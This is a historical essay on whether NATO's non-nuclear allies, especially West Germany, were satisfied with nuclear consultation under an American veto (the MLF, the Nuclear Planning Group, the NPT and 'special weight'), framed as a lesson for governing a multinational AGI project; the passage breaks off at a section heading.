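# Whether Consultation Without a Veto Satisfied America's Non-Nuclear Allies, and What That Implies for a Joint AGI Project

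## What non-nuclear allies wanted and what they were offered

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance formed in 1949 by the United States, Canada and several European countries, which promised to defend one another, above all against the Soviet Union. The armies of the Soviet Union and its allies were stronger than NATO's in Europe, so NATO relied on American nuclear weapons. The first arrived in Europe in September 1954, and by 1960 there were thousands, according to Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017).

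Britain had its own nuclear weapons, and France tested its first in 1960. NATO's other members depended on an American president to decide, possibly within hours, whether to use weapons that were often on their territory. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, several of these governments asked for a say in that decision. American officials offered them part-ownership of a nuclear-armed fleet, which was never created, and then a seat on a planning committee, which still meets. The United States kept a veto in both. The open questions are how much say this left the others, and whether they were content with it or simply had no better offer. A multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do, would raise a similar problem if one country held the decisive power and the smaller partners had to decide how much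 say to insist on.

### Two opposite fears

One fear was that America would not use its nuclear weapons when an ally needed them. This fear grew after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and it became clear that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities. Thomas L. Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote in *The Special Committee* (1966) that Europeans wondered whether a president would release nuclear weapons on their behalf if that invited retaliation against the United States. The American strategy of flexible response added to the doubt. It called for meeting an attack at the level it required, with conventional forces first, instead of threatening an all-out nuclear strike from the start. American planners thought this a more complete deterrent, but many Europeans took it as a sign that the Americans had become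 reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all.

The other fear was that America would use its weapons on an ally's soil without asking. West Germany had the most reason to fear this. More than twenty Soviet divisions stood in East Germany within 150 miles of the border, and NATO planned to meet an invasion partly by using tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for the battlefield, on German soil. Allies also worried about American nuclear use outside Europe. During the Korean War, British officials feared that American nuclear strikes in Asia might draw the Soviet Union into the war and end with atomic attacks on Britain, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO would have decided on nuclear use. Canadian officials had similar worries, so they would not give American bombers blanket permission to use Canadian bases and airspace.

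The West German government had both fears. In *Major Factors Underlying British and German Positions Regarding Nuclear Weapons* (1965), Hughes described a wish to depend less visibly on the United States "coupled with a horror of losing American protection". German planners asked for early use of nuclear weapons against an advancing army but did not want them fired in Germany. They reckoned that if the threat of early use was certain enough, the war would never start. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer went further in November 1961, reportedly saying that NATO should be able to order the use of atomic weapons without the president's prior authorisation, since everyone's fate might depend on a single hour in which nobody could reach the president.

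### Control, consultation and keys

These fears call for different remedies. An ally that fears abandonment wants positive control, the power to make a weapon or system be used, or at least an assurance that someone nearby has that power. An ally that fears becoming a battlefield wants negative control, the power to stop the weapon or system from being used, such as a veto. People at the time described the two as fingers on the trigger and fingers on the safety catch. The trouble with requiring fifteen governments to agree is that any one of them can then block use.

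Consultation gives neither kind of control, because it is only a promise to hear an ally's view before deciding, not to follow it. The promise that NATO ministers adopted at Athens in May 1962 varied with the kind of attack. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited". If it launched a large conventional attack, the ministers "anticipated" consultation. They agreed only for smaller or more ambiguous attacks that a decision to use nuclear weapons would be subject to prior consultation in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body. Even then, the text called for consultation only as time and circumstances allowed, which a 1985 US Senate report took to mean that it was not mandatory. Donald Rumsfeld, speaking for the United States at a NATO meeting in May 1974, told the allies that consultation was not even meant to produce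 a collective view.

Some allies did have a form of negative control over the weapons their own forces would deliver. In December 1957 NATO's heads of government agreed to store American warheads in Europe and to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who is always an American. American troops would keep custody of the warheads until the president released them, and allied troops would operate many of the aircraft, guns and missiles that carried them. Under this dual-key arrangement, the weapons that allied troops operated could be used only if both countries acted.

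Only some systems, such as the Jupiter missile in Italy, had two literal keys. The Italian government then asked for the same right over every nuclear weapon on its soil, which suggests it did not already have it. Aircraft and artillery often had no second key, and the host country's only check was that the pilots and gunners were its own.

That safeguard was weaker than it sounds. It worked as a veto only if the pilots and gunners waited for their own government's word, and in wartime they would have taken orders from SACEUR. *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes concern in Europe that allied units might fire on an international commander's order before anyone at home had approved. The safeguard also did not cover weapons that American units would fire themselves. These limits probably explain an apparent contradiction in Hughes's 1966 paper, where he wrote that West Germany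 already had a part in deciding on tactical weapons because of "two-key control", but had very little say in when and where nuclear weapons would be used in a war.

### The fleet and the committee

The Multilateral Force (MLF) was the American attempt to offer allies a share of ownership. Secretary of State Christian Herter proposed it in December 1960 as five submarines carrying eighty Polaris missiles, and in February 1963 President Kennedy switched to surface ships. *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* describes the later plan as 25 ships, configured as merchant vessels and armed with eight Polaris missiles each. Either NATO or a consortium of the contributing members would have owned the 200 missiles, as The Press reported in *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963). The crews would have been multinational, and to test the idea six allied countries supplied half the crew of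 an American warship, the USS Biddle, in 1964 and 1965. The governments never settled who would pay. Kustnetsov (2004), in *The Multilateral Force debates*, notes a British offer to meet 10 per cent of the cost, while Belgium was unwilling to raise its defence budget and Greece and Turkey would join only with American financial help. Kennedy's guidelines required a unanimous committee vote to fire the missiles, which preserved the American veto, and Adenauer accepted this in writing in April 1963. Since 95 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons would remain in American hands anyway, the force's purpose was political. It was meant to reassure the allies and keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb.

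The MLF split the allies and alarmed Soviet leaders, who saw mixed crews as a step towards a German bomb, and in December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing for it. Officials called joint ownership the "hardware solution", and West Germany, its keenest supporter, gave it up only gradually. Its replacement began on 31 May 1965, when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed to NATO's defence ministers in Paris that a "Select Committee" of four or five of them study how allies could take more part in nuclear planning. This grew into a Special Committee of ten countries, which first met in November 1965 and split its work among three groups, on data exchange, communications and nuclear planning.

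In December 1966 the ministers accepted the committee's recommendation and set up two permanent bodies: the Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee, which was open to every member, and the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), which did the detailed work. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the group had seven seats. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany held permanent seats, and the other three rotated yearly among the remaining eligible members. Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey held the rotating seats at the first meeting, in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. The rotation ended in 1979, and today every ally except France belongs. The NPG dealt with peacetime policy. In a war, any consultation about firing a nuclear weapon would have gone through the North Atlantic Council or its defence counterpart, the Defence Planning Committee.

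The seat offered standing as well as influence. NATO had just disbanded its Standing Group, and Hughes thought a permanent successor to McNamara's committee would be the alliance's only formal "inner circle". He expected membership to go a long way towards satisfying Germany's wish for standing beside Britain and France. It is less clear whether the seat also eased the two fears, since it carried neither positive nor negative control.

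### Credibility against consensus

Giving every ally a veto would have weakened deterrence. A nuclear threat deters only if the other side believes that someone can carry it out in time, and every government whose consent is necessary adds another chance of refusal or delay. An American policy paper of 1958 warned against even the appearance that the Council or a single member could veto the use of atomic weapons. West German officials, despite their own interest in a veto, conceded that "several fingers on the 'safety catch' would make deterrence less credible".

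If a nuclear strike needed every allied government's consent, it could fail to get approval in time even if each government was likely to agree. France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, which reduced the number of governments concerned from fifteen to fourteen. Suppose each of the fourteen has a 95 per cent chance of consenting in time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the fourteenth power, or 49 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the joint chance falls to 23 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of unanimous consent, each government would need a more than 99 per cent chance of consenting in time.

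The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Independence is also a strong assumption. Fourteen governments watching the same invasion under the same American pressure would tend to decide alike, and if they always made the same decision, the chance of unanimity would be 0.95. If each government has a 0.95 chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity cannot fall below 0.30, however their decisions are related. A chance of 0.49 is also not obviously too low, because a Soviet leader who faced even odds of nuclear war might well have decided not to invade.

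American officials also worried that an enemy might think it could stop NATO from reaching a decision by destroying one channel of consultation. Consultation would have been slow too, because ambassadors to the Council would have had to ask their capitals for instructions. In a 1975 NATO exercise, the requests took a long time just to reach the capitals.

Several people tried to solve the problem by shrinking the group or changing the voting rule. In 1962 Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, suggested weighted votes or a restricted group of deciding states, and the Americans accepted neither. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr, who named the problem "no annihilation without representation", proposed that all fifteen members decide by consensus in peacetime and that five of them decide by majority in war. On the figures above, five governments at 0.90 each produce a majority 99 per cent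 of the time. But three non-nuclear members could then have outvoted the United States and Britain, the two countries that owned the weapons, and it is hard to imagine a president agreeing to that.

The most attractive rule for any single ally is a veto for itself and for nobody else, because one veto weakens deterrence little and the damage comes from the other thirteen. Kustnetsov notes that German negotiators faced this problem over the MLF, when they worried about the veto that other Europeans would have over weapons used on German territory. A host country could therefore ask for a veto over strikes on its own soil and still oppose a general right of veto. The Americans could also expect that granting any such right would lead to further requests.

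### How to tell whether an ally was satisfied

Most of the allies said little in public about any of this, but their silence alone does not show that they were satisfied. In June 1963 a State Department survey, Hughes's *Evidence of Satisfaction or Dissatisfaction in European NATO Countries* (1963), tried to establish which allies minded having no share in control. It rated Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Greece as relatively satisfied and West Germany as increasingly restive. Denmark and Norway did not want a share at all. The survey found no authoritative statement either way from Turkey. Yet Turkey joined the working group on the MLF four months later, and its defence minister attended the first meeting of the NPG in 1967, so the Turkish government evidently cared about having a place.

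The allies' statements are not much easier to interpret. Hughes warned that allies who called for a share in "control" might want only a voice in strategy, and that positions which seemed clear tended to change when an actual case tested them. Support for a new scheme did not prove discontent with the old one either. Belgian and Dutch leaders backed sharing proposals partly to head off a German bomb, not to gain control of nuclear weapons themselves.

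Even open acceptance is weak evidence of satisfaction when an ally has no alternative. Hughes wrote in 1965 that the Germans would in the end "have no choice but to take whatever they are finally offered", even if it was disappointingly little. A government in that position will probably sign the communiqué and thank the Americans, whether or not it is pleased.

Conduct is a better guide than words, and five questions about it can be put to each ally:

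- Did it stop asking for more? An ally that keeps pressing is plainly not satisfied. One that stops may be content, or may have worked out that the answer will always be no.
- Did it turn down a stronger right when it could have had one? This is the most telling evidence, because the ally had a real alternative and preferred what it had. It needs an actual offer, or at least a request that American officials would probably have granted.
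- Did it forgo its own weapons? This counts only where a national bomb was a live option. West Germany had formally undertaken not to make nuclear weapons, and going back on that would have angered the Soviet Union and its own allies together, so its restraint cannot be credited to the NPG alone.
- Did it keep hosting? A host country can ask for the weapons to leave, which gives it a lever that does not depend on an American concession. Keeping them may show contentment, or it may show fear of what the Americans would do next.
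- Did its advice change decisions? This measures what consultation was worth, which is not quite the same as whether the ally liked it. Italy's main motive, in the judgement of Hughes, was to belong to any important NATO body, and a government with that aim could be happy with its seat even if nobody ever acted on what it said there.

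## West Germany and the jointly owned fleet, 1965–1969

West Germany is the most important case because by 1966 it was the only ally without nuclear weapons that was still pressing for a larger nuclear role. It got a permanent seat on the NPG. In 1969 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and the nuclear powers promise not to transfer them to any country or group of countries. That ruled out the MLF and anything like it. The German government may have accepted this outcome because it was content with it, because it had run out of alternatives, or because it gave way to American threats. Each explanation implies a different order of events, so the dates can help distinguish them.

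### An American estimate from September 1966

American officials took up the question before the NPG existed. On 22 September 1966 Hughes finished his paper on whether the Special Committee could satisfy European nuclear wishes. The next day the defence ministers of the five countries in its planning group were to meet in Rome and discuss making it permanent. He thought Europeans wanted a nuclear role for security and status, and that a committee could go some way towards meeting both wishes.

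On security, he took seriously the German worry about invasion and nuclear war on German soil. But the fear of war had eased since the early 1960s, when a supposed Soviet lead in missiles and the Berlin crisis had made an attack seem possible. The committee could show German ministers what the weapons could and could not do, and teach the Americans what troubled the Germans. If NATO could also find a way to consult quickly in an emergency, the Europeans might come to believe they would have a say in where and when the weapons were fired.

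Hughes was counting on the prestige of belonging to an inner circle, and he thought a role in deployment and targeting would add to that prestige.

He answered that a permanent successor to the committee "may well suffice" to satisfy what remained of both wishes, if it kept up the momentum of the previous sixteen months. He expected German leaders to keep asking for a hardware solution, if only for the record, but with less and less conviction. He thought only a sharp rise in East-West tension was likely to reverse the trend.

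Hughes was writing a secret paper for his own superiors, so he had little reason to flatter the Germans. But he was an American judging an American proposal, he was making a forecast, and much of his evidence was how German ministers had behaved in front of Americans. His security argument was the weaker half of his case because it depended on emergency procedures that NATO had not worked out. The delays in the 1975 exercise suggest that NATO still had not worked them out nine years later.

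### What German leaders said, June 1965 to September 1966

Hughes went through the committee's meetings in order, so readers can date the change in the German position. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, used German and American archives to find out what German leaders said between meetings.

On 8 June 1965, a week after McNamara proposed the committee, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told him in Washington that he favoured the idea. Officials in Bonn, the West German capital, were more guarded. They told the American embassy they worried that people would see the committee as a substitute for a joint force.

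The defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, said much the same when the ten ministers first met in Paris on 27 November 1965. He told them that no country could depend entirely on other countries' decisions for its security, and that the committee could not replace a collective nuclear force. Afterwards his officials repeated this to the Americans in private and complained about the heavy British presence in the working groups. Von Hassel also turned down McNamara's offer to have the committee study joint ownership. Lahti explains that he was trying to protect the hardware schemes, presumably because he expected a committee to discuss them until they were abandoned.

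Three weeks later Erhard took the request to President Johnson. By then the Germans had stopped asking for a new fleet and wanted a jointly owned force of existing weapons, with mixed crews and an American veto. Erhard argued in a memorandum that studies in the planning group would probably not be enough. He told Johnson that "it was impossible to assume that Germany will go forever without a nuclear deterrent". The historian Marc Trachtenberg took this to mean a German deterrent, but Lahti thinks a credible American or joint one might have satisfied Erhard.

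The planning group held its first full meeting in Washington on 17 and 18 February 1966. McNamara said that in three hours he had learned more about his colleagues' views than in the previous five years. Von Hassel repeated that the committee would not in itself satisfy German interests, but this time he did not bring up a collective force alongside that point. When the group met again in London on 28 and 29 April, he left out his usual statement reserving the German position, and Hughes described him as relaxed about hardware.

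The London meeting dealt with tactical nuclear weapons, which concerned the Germans most. The ministers agreed that these weapons had definite limitations. Because of fallout on allied territory and the danger of escalation, they found it hard to say whether NATO would gain by using them first in anything short of general war. Hearing the Americans discuss the destruction of his country as a problem for NATO may have done more to quiet von Hassel than having a seat at the meeting.

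Outside the committee, West Germany kept up the request for longer. In February Erhard wrote to Johnson that once a joint force existed, West Germany could make further promises about not having nuclear weapons. In March his government sent other governments a "Peace Note" in which it still favoured shared responsibility for nuclear defence within NATO.

On 26 July 1966 the British defence minister proposed removing joint ownership, which an American draft had included, from the list of subjects for the permanent planning group. Von Hassel agreed, on condition that the record showed that the ministers had not ruled out discussing it. Eight months earlier, West Germany had been demanding a collective force. On 26 September Erhard told Johnson that "nobody was expecting a hardware solution any longer", as long as the German people knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy. Alberque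 notes that American officials had planned to use Erhard's visit to end the MLF.

### Whether the seat explains the change

West Germany's demand for a jointly owned fleet weakened after the committee began its real work, as it should have if a seat on the committee satisfied the Germans. Erhard pressed hardest in December 1965, when the committee had held only an opening meeting. Von Hassel eased off after the meetings of February and April 1966, where the Americans explained how they chose targets and what weapons they had.

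A satisfied government should also have dropped its claim to joint ownership, and West Germany did not quite do that, since von Hassel's condition in July left the subject open for later. The Germans also reserved judgement on their seat in the NPG. In December 1966 Gerhard Schröder, who had been Erhard's foreign minister and had just become defence minister (he was no relation of the later chancellor), told the Americans that his government would have to see how the NPG worked before there was a non-proliferation treaty. He also wanted more security assurances.

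However, the Germans may never have wanted the hardware very much. Kurt Birrenbach, a Christian Democrat who handled much of the contact with Washington, told a reporter in November 1965 that the government was holding to the demand for bargaining reasons and really wanted status. The reporter passed this on to the Americans. In December, Erhard told the former American high commissioner John McCloy that he would not insist on a force if it was unfeasible, but wanted to avoid having to join a treaty "without having achieved participation in nuclear affairs". In February 1966, a German foreign ministry official proposed to keep talking about a joint force so that the Americans would feel pressed to offer something. Lahti reports all three, and they agree with what Henry Kissinger, then an outside adviser to the US government, heard in Germany that January, which was that most leading politicians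 and the military were more interested in detailed consultation than in ownership. Erhard complained to Kissinger that several Americans had told the Germans to demand ownership, and that Washington had then cooled on the idea.

This would make the seat closer to what the Germans had wanted than their public statements suggest. I would give these remarks more weight than similar ones from after 1966. A government that has lost an argument has good reason to say it was bluffing, but in the winter of 1965 the Germans had not yet clearly lost. The officials in the foreign ministry, however, did want hardware. They thought the planning group was not enough, and they wanted some nuclear option in case NATO began to break up in 1969, when its members would become free to leave.

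It is also unclear how the Germans would have answered a better offer, because they never received one. In the autumn of 1965 the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, drafted a plan to treat West Germany almost as well as Britain, including joint decisions on the use of American weapons kept in Germany. Lahti found that nobody presented the plan to the Germans before Erhard's visit in December.

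### The routes that closed

Opponents blocked every other way of getting a share in nuclear weapons. British ministers had never liked the idea of West Germany sharing ownership. Their own proposal, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, would have pooled mainly British and American bombers and submarines, with a small jointly owned element for the other allies. By July 1966 some members of the British government wanted to use the creation of the NPG to end all discussion of hardware. French leaders opposed the MLF because it would strengthen American leadership of NATO. The most threatening opposition came from the Soviet Union, whose foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said in December 1964 that his government would treat an MLF "in whatever form" as a hostile act. In the US Congress, the committee that oversaw atomic energy opposed giving any ally control.

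Two arrangements outside NATO were no more promising. In autumn 1964, Erhard suggested that West Germany and the United States could share nuclear weapons between themselves if the allies could not agree on the MLF. According to Alberque, Johnson warned him not to pursue the idea. The other possible partner was France, which was leaving NATO's command structure. The historians Badalassi and Gloriant write that nuclear matters had become a taboo between the French and German governments.

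The dates also fit the explanation that the Germans retreated for lack of alternatives, if what counts is when they realised that a route had closed. Johnson stopped pressing for the MLF in December 1964, yet the Germans renewed their demand in the autumn of 1965. They were getting conflicting messages from the Americans. Supporters of the fleet in the State Department still wanted a hardware solution, and the American diplomat Thomas Finletter urged the Germans to press their demands on Johnson, so the route looked more open from Bonn than it was. In December 1965 Johnson told Erhard directly that a new nuclear system would be wasteful, and the German demand weakened over the next four months.

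The plan for a jointly owned fleet, the MLF, formally ended through the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American draft of August 1965 would have allowed such a force, and American officials had persuaded the British not to present a draft that would have banned one. The Soviet draft of September 1965 seemed to prohibit NATO's existing nuclear arrangements as well as the MLF. That October, Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff suggested that the Soviet negotiators might give up the language against existing arrangements if the Americans gave up the MLF.

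That is more or less what happened a year later. In the last week of September 1966, while Erhard was in Washington, American and Soviet negotiators in New York worked out a text that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to a group of states. In return, the Soviet side dropped wording against training allied forces, keeping weapons on allied territory and "participation in" nuclear arrangements. The Americans had feared that this last phrase might cover consultation, so the bargain was a good one for the NPG. Lahti thinks the MLF, which neither Kennedy nor Johnson had really wanted, probably helped as something to trade away.

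The Germans had no part in the trade. *Consultations with the FRG* (Moser, 1967), an internal memo by an official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, records who knew what and when. The agency's director, William Foster, told Schröder and von Hassel in Bonn in July 1966 that he personally saw no sense in holding out for hardware, although American policy had not changed. On 18 October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk decided to show the Soviet negotiators new wording that excluded joint ownership before raising it with the Germans or the other allies. He reasoned that there was no use in stirring them up until he knew that the Soviets were serious, and that nothing would be binding until the allies had been heard.

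Rusk authorised the American ambassador to NATO to tell the allies that the United States would neither transfer nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries nor give up control of its own. He thought this should forewarn the Germans. He gave the text itself to the German foreign minister and four others in December, at about the time NATO's ministers set up the NPG. Alberque says the allies first saw a text on 15 October, but that is the day Rusk sent it to Johnson for approval. Moser's account, written within months of the events, is more reliable.

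The trade therefore did not cause the German retreat. Von Hassel had gone quiet in April and Erhard had conceded in September, before Rusk made his decision. In October the Germans lost the option of changing their minds, which von Hassel had taken care to protect in July. They also learned the limits of consultation, since the United States decided the nuclear question that mattered most to West Germany and told its government afterwards, in the same months that it was building a body to consult its allies about nuclear weapons.

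### Whether American threats did the work

Gene Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's conduct between 1954 and 1969 that promising to protect an ally may not be enough to keep it from seeking the bomb, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, explains the reasoning in more detail. An exposed ally can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it will want its own weapons as insurance, however many promises it receives. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it does not. How well this works depends on how much the ally relies on the protector's forces.

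The evidence for the first half of the argument is strong. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of twenty-seven American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American troops, a treaty guarantee and American warheads alongside its own forces, yet on his account its leaders were still interested in the bomb. He concluded that they backed away only because the United States combined threats with assurances.

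Events in 1966 offer some support. George McGhee, the American ambassador in Bonn, told Washington that West Germany had "no hope at all of ever obtaining a national force". If it tried, he expected that the United States would withdraw its troops and the Soviet Union would probably attack first. American intelligence estimated in January 1966 that the Germans would need two years to reach a first test, and by April it had cut the estimate to one year. West Germany was also under financial pressure. It bought American and British arms to offset the cost of foreign troops on its soil, but Erhard was short of money and wanted to buy less. The British were threatening to withdraw troops over this, and many in the US Congress wanted to bring Americans home. Erhard gave up on nuclear hardware during the same visit to Washington at which he had to discuss these payments.

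But the ambassador made his prediction to his own government, so it was not a threat to the Germans, although they could probably have reached the same conclusion themselves. During the dispute over payments, American officials kept assuring the Germans that their commitment was strong, and the governments reached a compromise in the spring of 1967. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the retreat to threats, because the pressure over payments peaked in the autumn of 1966, months after von Hassel had relaxed.

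The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Illusions and Protectorate Reality*, the abstract of a talk by the historian Andreas Lutsch, outlines his case that Adenauer's government never made a committed attempt to get national control of nuclear weapons between 1956 and 1963. Lutsch, who has worked in more than twenty archives on West German nuclear policy, describes a government that had illusions about nuclear weapons and was in practice an American protectorate. If he is right, there was less for American threats to stop. Alexander Lanoszka, who studied West Germany from 1954 to 1970, also thinks that coercion mattered less than people assume. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance* lists his propositions, including that an ally's economic or technological reliance on its protector works better than threats,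 and that the protector's conventional troops on the spot are crucial to reassurance.

Miller finds Gerzhoy persuasive on the whole but objects that Johnson's decision to drop the MLF seems to have undermined American assurances and led the Germans to flirt with nuclear weapons again. If so, the prospect of joint ownership had helped reassure them, and something had to replace it. Gerzhoy himself names consultation on strategy as one of two American assurances, along with troops. So even if he is right, consultation was part of what the Germans got for their restraint.

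The larger problem with using his argument here is that threats of abandonment can explain why West Germany did not build a bomb, but are less help in explaining why it stopped asking for a share in a force under American veto. West Germany could make that request without breaking any promise, and some American officials were encouraging it.

### The treaty, 1966–1975

Erhard's government fell in November 1966, partly over the payments and partly over quarrels in his own party. The Christian Democrats formed a new coalition with the Social Democrats under Kurt Georg Kiesinger, with Willy Brandt as foreign minister and Franz Josef Strauss, the leader of the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party, as finance minister. German support for a jointly owned force declined when Erhard left, and the argument moved to whether to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Germany's behavior over the next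 three years is a fair test of all three explanations.

In February 1967 Kiesinger complained that the Americans had not kept his government informed about the treaty, and McGhee reported that Germans felt they had received "a fait accompli". Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, told the Americans that the treaty would make inequality in Europe permanent. He said West Germany had been able to accept an unequal position so far because deeper nuclear sharing remained possible, though he conceded that the NPG might still become useful. In April the Germans gave the Americans a list of demands that one historian counts at 52 points. Many concerned civilian nuclear industry and how long the treaty would last, so the Germans were objecting to more than the loss of the fleet.

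An American briefing paper from the same month, the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traced the German objections to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for good without some progress towards reunifying the country. The Germans saw little benefit in the treaty but expected enormous pressure to sign it.

One would not expect a government satisfied with the NPG to act this way, yet the Germans clearly did not want to lose their seat. In January 1967 Heinrich Knappstein, the ambassador in Washington, went through the draft treaty with Foster. They discussed NPG consultations and whether a future European federation could have nuclear weapons, among other subjects, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967). Alberque reports that German diplomats put twelve detailed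 questions to Foster that month. Foster assured them that the treaty would allow consultation, the stationing of American weapons and the training of German forces on the aircraft and missiles that carried them, and they said his answers satisfied them. Kieninger, in *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation*, goes further and calls German involvement in nuclear sharing the precondition for the treaty. In his view the NPG gave West Germany a greater voice in decisions on nuclear use while ruling out a German bomb. The German questions support the more modest claim that the government would have found it much harder to sign a treaty that took away its seat.

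The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, but Kiesinger's government never signed it, which suggests that American pressure was not decisive. Rusk and Johnson had chosen patience and friendly persuasion over open pressure, though McGhee thought some pressure might be necessary in the end. Strauss had written to Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would fight the treaty, and in the late summer of 1968 he told colleagues that he would end his party's alliance with the Christian Democrats if the government signed. Brandt wanted to sign by early autumn to improve relations with Eastern Europe.

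In August 1968 Soviet troops crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia. Hughes had thought that this sort of rise in tension might revive the German demand for hardware, and it should also have made American protection more valuable. Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany refused to sign the NPT. Their answers are in the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, which introduces documents that Lutsch contributed. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's disarmament commissioner, expected little objective damage and at most some annoyance among American Democrats. Grewe thought that NATO would be better off if the treaty failed. He conceded that relations would be severely strained if it failed because West Germany had not signed, but he believed that West Germany could get through it. Both men opposed the treaty, so they had reason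 to play down the risks, but neither seems to have expected the Americans to leave. The quarrel that followed was over whether to sign and on what terms, and a jointly owned fleet does not seem to have come up again.

The lack of alternatives explains more of this than satisfaction or threats do. The Wilson Center describes a widespread opinion in West Germany that the country had no real choice but to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It also quotes an American diplomat who wrote in late 1967 that among the fifty or sixty top politicians and officials "there is not one who supports the NPT". Both opinions were compatible with delay, and Kiesinger put off the decision until after the next election.

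That election, on 28 September 1969, brought Brandt to power in a coalition with the Liberals. His government signed the treaty on 28 November, seventeen months after it had opened for signature. None of the three explanations would have predicted the date, because it depended on a change of government. Brandt's reasons mainly concerned détente rather than NATO. He had argued in 1968 that the credibility of German détente policy depended on joining the treaty, and signing was a first step in his opening to Eastern Europe, which led to a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1970.

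The government attached a note and a declaration setting out its conditions. *Bonn und die Bombe* (Kuentzel 2014) reprints both, along with another declaration of 2 May 1975, the year West Germany ratified. Ratification was delayed by more than five years, partly because opponents had long feared that the Soviet Union might one day argue that keeping American weapons in Germany, or taking part in NATO's nuclear arrangements, broke the treaty. They were still raising the ambiguity in its first two articles when parliament voted on ratification in February 1974. By then the Germans had used their place in the NPG to ask for a say over nuclear weapons fired on or from their own soil, which membership did not give them.

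## West Germany and weapons used on its own soil, 1967–1986

After giving up on owning part of a nuclear fleet, the West German government began in 1967 to seek a firmer say over what would happen if a NATO commander asked to fire a nuclear weapon in Germany.

NATO's adoption of flexible response in 1967 made the possible use of nuclear weapons on West German soil a more pressing concern. If conventional forces failed to hold an attack, NATO might next fire a nuclear demonstration shot or make a few selective strikes on military targets. *No Annihilation Without Representation* notes that the strategy confined selective strikes to NATO territory, the sea and the territory of the Soviet Union's allies. NATO would strike the Soviet Union itself only in a general nuclear response. A limited nuclear war could therefore have wrecked both German states and spared the two superpowers. In *The State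 of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (1969), William Rogers, the new secretary of state, told President Nixon that the battlefield weapons Americans called tactical were strategic to Europeans.

### The requests of 1967

The Germans asked the American government to notify them immediately whenever SACEUR requested selective release of nuclear weapons that NATO would fire from or on German soil, and to consult them before anyone decided on release. They also asked that German forces under SACEUR's orders be required to get their own government's confirmation before carrying out a selective nuclear strike.

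Only the last of these would have given the Germans negative control. It would have closed a gap in the dual-key arrangement by requiring German pilots and gunners to wait for their own government's approval. It would not have covered weapons that American units fired in Germany. For those, the Germans asked only for notice and a chance to give their views. This was a modest request, especially since Italy and some other host countries already had formal consent agreements.

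In March 1968 President Johnson received a memorandum about consulting the Germans on nuclear release, and his administration reached an agreement with them on consultation. The agreement seems to have fallen well short of what the Germans had proposed. By July 1972 they were seeking reassurance from the Nixon administration that they would have a chance to influence a decision to release nuclear weapons, which they would have had less need to do if they could already stop their own forces from firing.

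### Special weight

The Germans also took their case to the rest of the alliance. In April 1967, the month in which the NPG first met, they insisted that host countries should have a "special influence" on decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. They defined three classes of such countries:

- a country on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons
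- a country that provided the warheads
- a country that provided or manned the aircraft, guns or missiles that would deliver them

The Germans had asked for influence on the decision and received a promise that others would give their views extra weight. Nobody fixed how much, and the United States would usually do the weighing. The formula also counted the United States, which provided nearly all the warheads, among the countries most affected. If a German artillery unit wanted to fire an American shell at Soviet tanks inside West Germany, West Germany would qualify on two grounds, as the target territory and as the country supplying the crew, while the United States would qualify only as the supplier of the warhead. If an American unit fired the same shell, the United States would qualify on two grounds and West Germany on one.

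The formula did help the Germans in one way, because it distinguished them from allies whose territory and forces were not involved. In both examples, no third country has a special claim. A president short of time would have had grounds to telephone the chancellor first and most of the other allies later. That suited the West German government, which wanted the Americans to hear its view without waiting for everyone else's.

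The agreement to consult did not limit what a president could do. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), requested by a congressional subcommittee, concluded that it "hardly constitutes a constraint on his authority". A president could skip consultation if time was short, or if he judged that circumstances required it, for example because he needed surprise. The paper, which drew only on public information, found little reason to doubt that a president would consult the allies as long as he thought it would do no harm.

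### The questionnaire of 1968

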